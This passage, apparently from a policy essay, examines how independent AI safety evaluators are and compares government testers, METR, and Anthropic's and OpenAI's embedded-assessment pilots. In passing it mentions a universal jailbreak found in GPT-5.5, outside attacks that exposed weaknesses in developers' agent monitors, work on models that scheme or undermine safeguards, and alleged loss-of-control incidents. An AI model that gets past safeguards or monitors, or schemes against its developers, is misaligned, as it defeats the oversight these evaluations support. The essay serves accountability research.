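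Kimi K3 is Chinese, as are the DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI had assessed in its own reports. The public has therefore learned more from CAISI about Chinese models than about the American models that most Americans use.

The administration has said little about its reasons. Asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman said that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to have a bigger role in evaluation. A security argument is easy to make, because a report on a model's best hacking skills could help attackers choose which model to steal or misuse, and could reveal to rival governments how much American testers know.

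This is a good argument for withholding attack methods and some results on unreleased models. It is a weaker argument for withholding overall scores on models that customers already use, and UK AISI has published such results for American models. The halt was also meant to last while agencies carried out the order. They had finished the testing framework by early August, yet in November the Associated Press still described the reports as stopped.

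Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had ended, according to the Associated Press. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that treating model safety as a national-security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. CAISI's mandate leaves out some of those subjects, so publishing its reports again would address only some of his concerns.

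The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting and applying the standard for hacking tests. It also criticises how the order handles "trusted partners", whom officials and developers can choose for early access without any published criteria. A power company that asked for early access and didn't get it couldn't check whether the decision was fair. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does.

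### UK AISI's independence

UK AISI is at least as close to political power as CAISI, since it belongs to a department under the prime minister. It still publishes results, including unflattering ones about GPT-6 Astra and about its own agents. This shows that a tester close to a head of government can publish bad results, though ministers could still change their minds about allowing it. Most leading developers are also not British, so a bad result is less awkward for the British government than for the American one.

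UK AISI depends mainly on the developers. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix worked.

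*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a similar warning from 2023 that METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, still needed to test the final version of GPT-4 before anyone could reliably judge the model's most worrying abilities. Three years later, a government tester with a large budget was in much the same position, because more funding doesn't give testers more time with the finished model.

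### How METR works with developers

METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free tokens. Its donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and UK AISI, so a government tester helps fund a private one. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, about seven times CAISI's annual budget, although donors may pay it over several years. Donors can have strong views about AI, but they don't usually lose sales when a tester reports bad results.

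A tester that refuses payment from AI companies still needs them to give it access. For a May 2026 report on the risks from AI agents inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' private reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public evidence METR could disclose. None of the companies had editorial control over the public report. This keeps the companies from changing METR's conclusions, but readers may see a conclusion without the evidence for it. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR tries to mark the conclusions that rely on evidence readers can't see.

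A contract can restrict an evaluator more than this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Some clause of this kind is reasonable, but if the company can decide afterwards what counts as confidential, it has close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

Developers have let METR publish criticism. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and published their findings in October. Both projects tested a narrow target that the company could repair. A company would find it harder to tolerate a finding that it should not have released a profitable model.

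### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". Evaluators inside a company can follow training as it happens, speak to staff and investigate things a tester of the finished model would never see.

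Anthropic compares hosting independent evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't make them leave.

According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating on 5 October for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, or barring evaluators from working for another developer at the same time. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

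The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several developers' secrets would be an even more attractive target.

On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR than had seemed likely from the earlier negotiations. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, privileged legal advice or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without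 revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- The third, which METR has, adds employee-like access.

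Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements and rules out evaluators who hold its shares. Anthropic's choice of Accenture fits this requirement less well, because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large and probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a reason to want Anthropic's products to sell. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 people signed the letter, which also asks for protection against retaliation.

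### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI took longer, and its plans met an early setback in October, when it dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The public can't tell which side is right, but employees who fear for their jobs may tell an evaluator less.

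In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards.
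- Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the numbers inside models, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI fix undesired behaviour.

Goodfire's work seems closer to consulting than to assessment, because OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. The other three can publish their conclusions, but under significant restrictions.

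Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

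That last restriction matters because much of the danger may come from such models. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor could not have published its results on the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives someone senior a chance to act on them, but the public would have to trust that committee.

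Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

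Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

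The critics are right about the promise, but the pilots are still an improvement on what came before. For the Hugging Face investigation, three outside researchers first got two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days between them, compared with roughly 500 for six people working full time for four months. There was so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

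According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report, although the researchers said its main conclusions stayed the same. Control over emphasis can still matter a great deal, because many readers see only the opening paragraphs.

A larger gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The METR project is also narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed. Even excellent work on the assessors' questions could leave the public unsure whether OpenAI kept its commitments.

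### The White House accord and state audit laws

OpenAI presented its pilots partly as a way to fulfil the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) signed the voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

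The accord includes Meta, which is not among the five developers known to have agreements with CAISI. But it sets no procedure for the reviews, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. A signatory could therefore hire a friendly consultancy for a brief review and plausibly claim to have complied. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. One remaining role is running tests that depend on classified knowledge.

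State legislators have also taken up auditing, in Illinois's SB 315 and two California measures. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let California approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would have a reason to seek an audit because certification would give them some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and give people a way to report misconduct by them, which would make bad auditors easier to identify.

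Legal protection could also encourage companies to choose the auditor most likely to certify them. Suppose that five honest auditors would estimate a model's chance of a serious failure at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%. A company that knows how they tend to estimate can hire the first one and truthfully report an independent estimate of 2%. If the state assigned auditors at random, the reported figure would average 5%. An audit law should therefore regulate who appoints auditors as well as who can be one.

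States can also obtain information through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general says were 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judge can order a company to hand over documents, so the case could reveal things that an embedded evaluator would have to redact. But any disclosure would come only after the harm, and much of the material might remain sealed.

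### Ways to make testers more independent

Congress could make CAISSI a statutory tester with a secure budget, a right to examine models and a duty to publish. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. A tester with similar powers would not need to please developers, and it could examine models they would rather not submit. Its main weakness would be political control, since a president might still appoint a compliant director or classify awkward results. Publication deadlines would help, because outsiders could at least see that a report was missing.

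The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for federally funded research centres would change less. Its candidates include Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres could check the NSA's classified benchmarks without relying on developers' money, and agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres depend on government contracts, so they are better placed to catch an honest mistake than to resist political pressure. Checking the benchmarks would also take time from a review that lasts at most 30 days, unless the centres did it before any model arrived.

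Accredited private auditors could test more models than one small agency. Scale AI's 2025 partnership with the US institute was an early version of this idea. The government helped design the tests, and the company ran them. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* says developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so a bad result could stay private. An audit law could prevent this by requiring every result to be sent to the regulator.

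The harder problem is deciding what an accredited auditor must be able to do. Anka Reuel, one of the Stanford researchers who criticised OpenAI's system card, told NPR that evaluators haven't worked out how to test even the simplest AI systems effectively. Accreditation can show that an auditor followed a standard and had no conflict of interest, but if the standard is poor, it will mainly give official approval to weak tests.

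METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the best current model for depth of access. The evaluators can investigate a problem while the developer can still fix it, publish without approval and complain openly about redactions. The arrangement also doesn't require Congress to act. But Anthropic chose METR, limits what it can see and can decline to continue the arrangement. METR will probably be careful not to lose access that no other evaluator has, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it.

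Stable outside funding would reduce some of that pressure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments and philanthropists pay for continuous evaluation outside the developers. A shared fund could go further and assign evaluators to companies. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, but they would no longer choose their evaluators.

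Evaluators can also make their own independence easier to judge. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare the access and publication rights behind two reports, much as they compare token budgets and harnesses. Developers could also commit to announcing when they end an evaluator's access and to letting the evaluator publish its own account of the reason.
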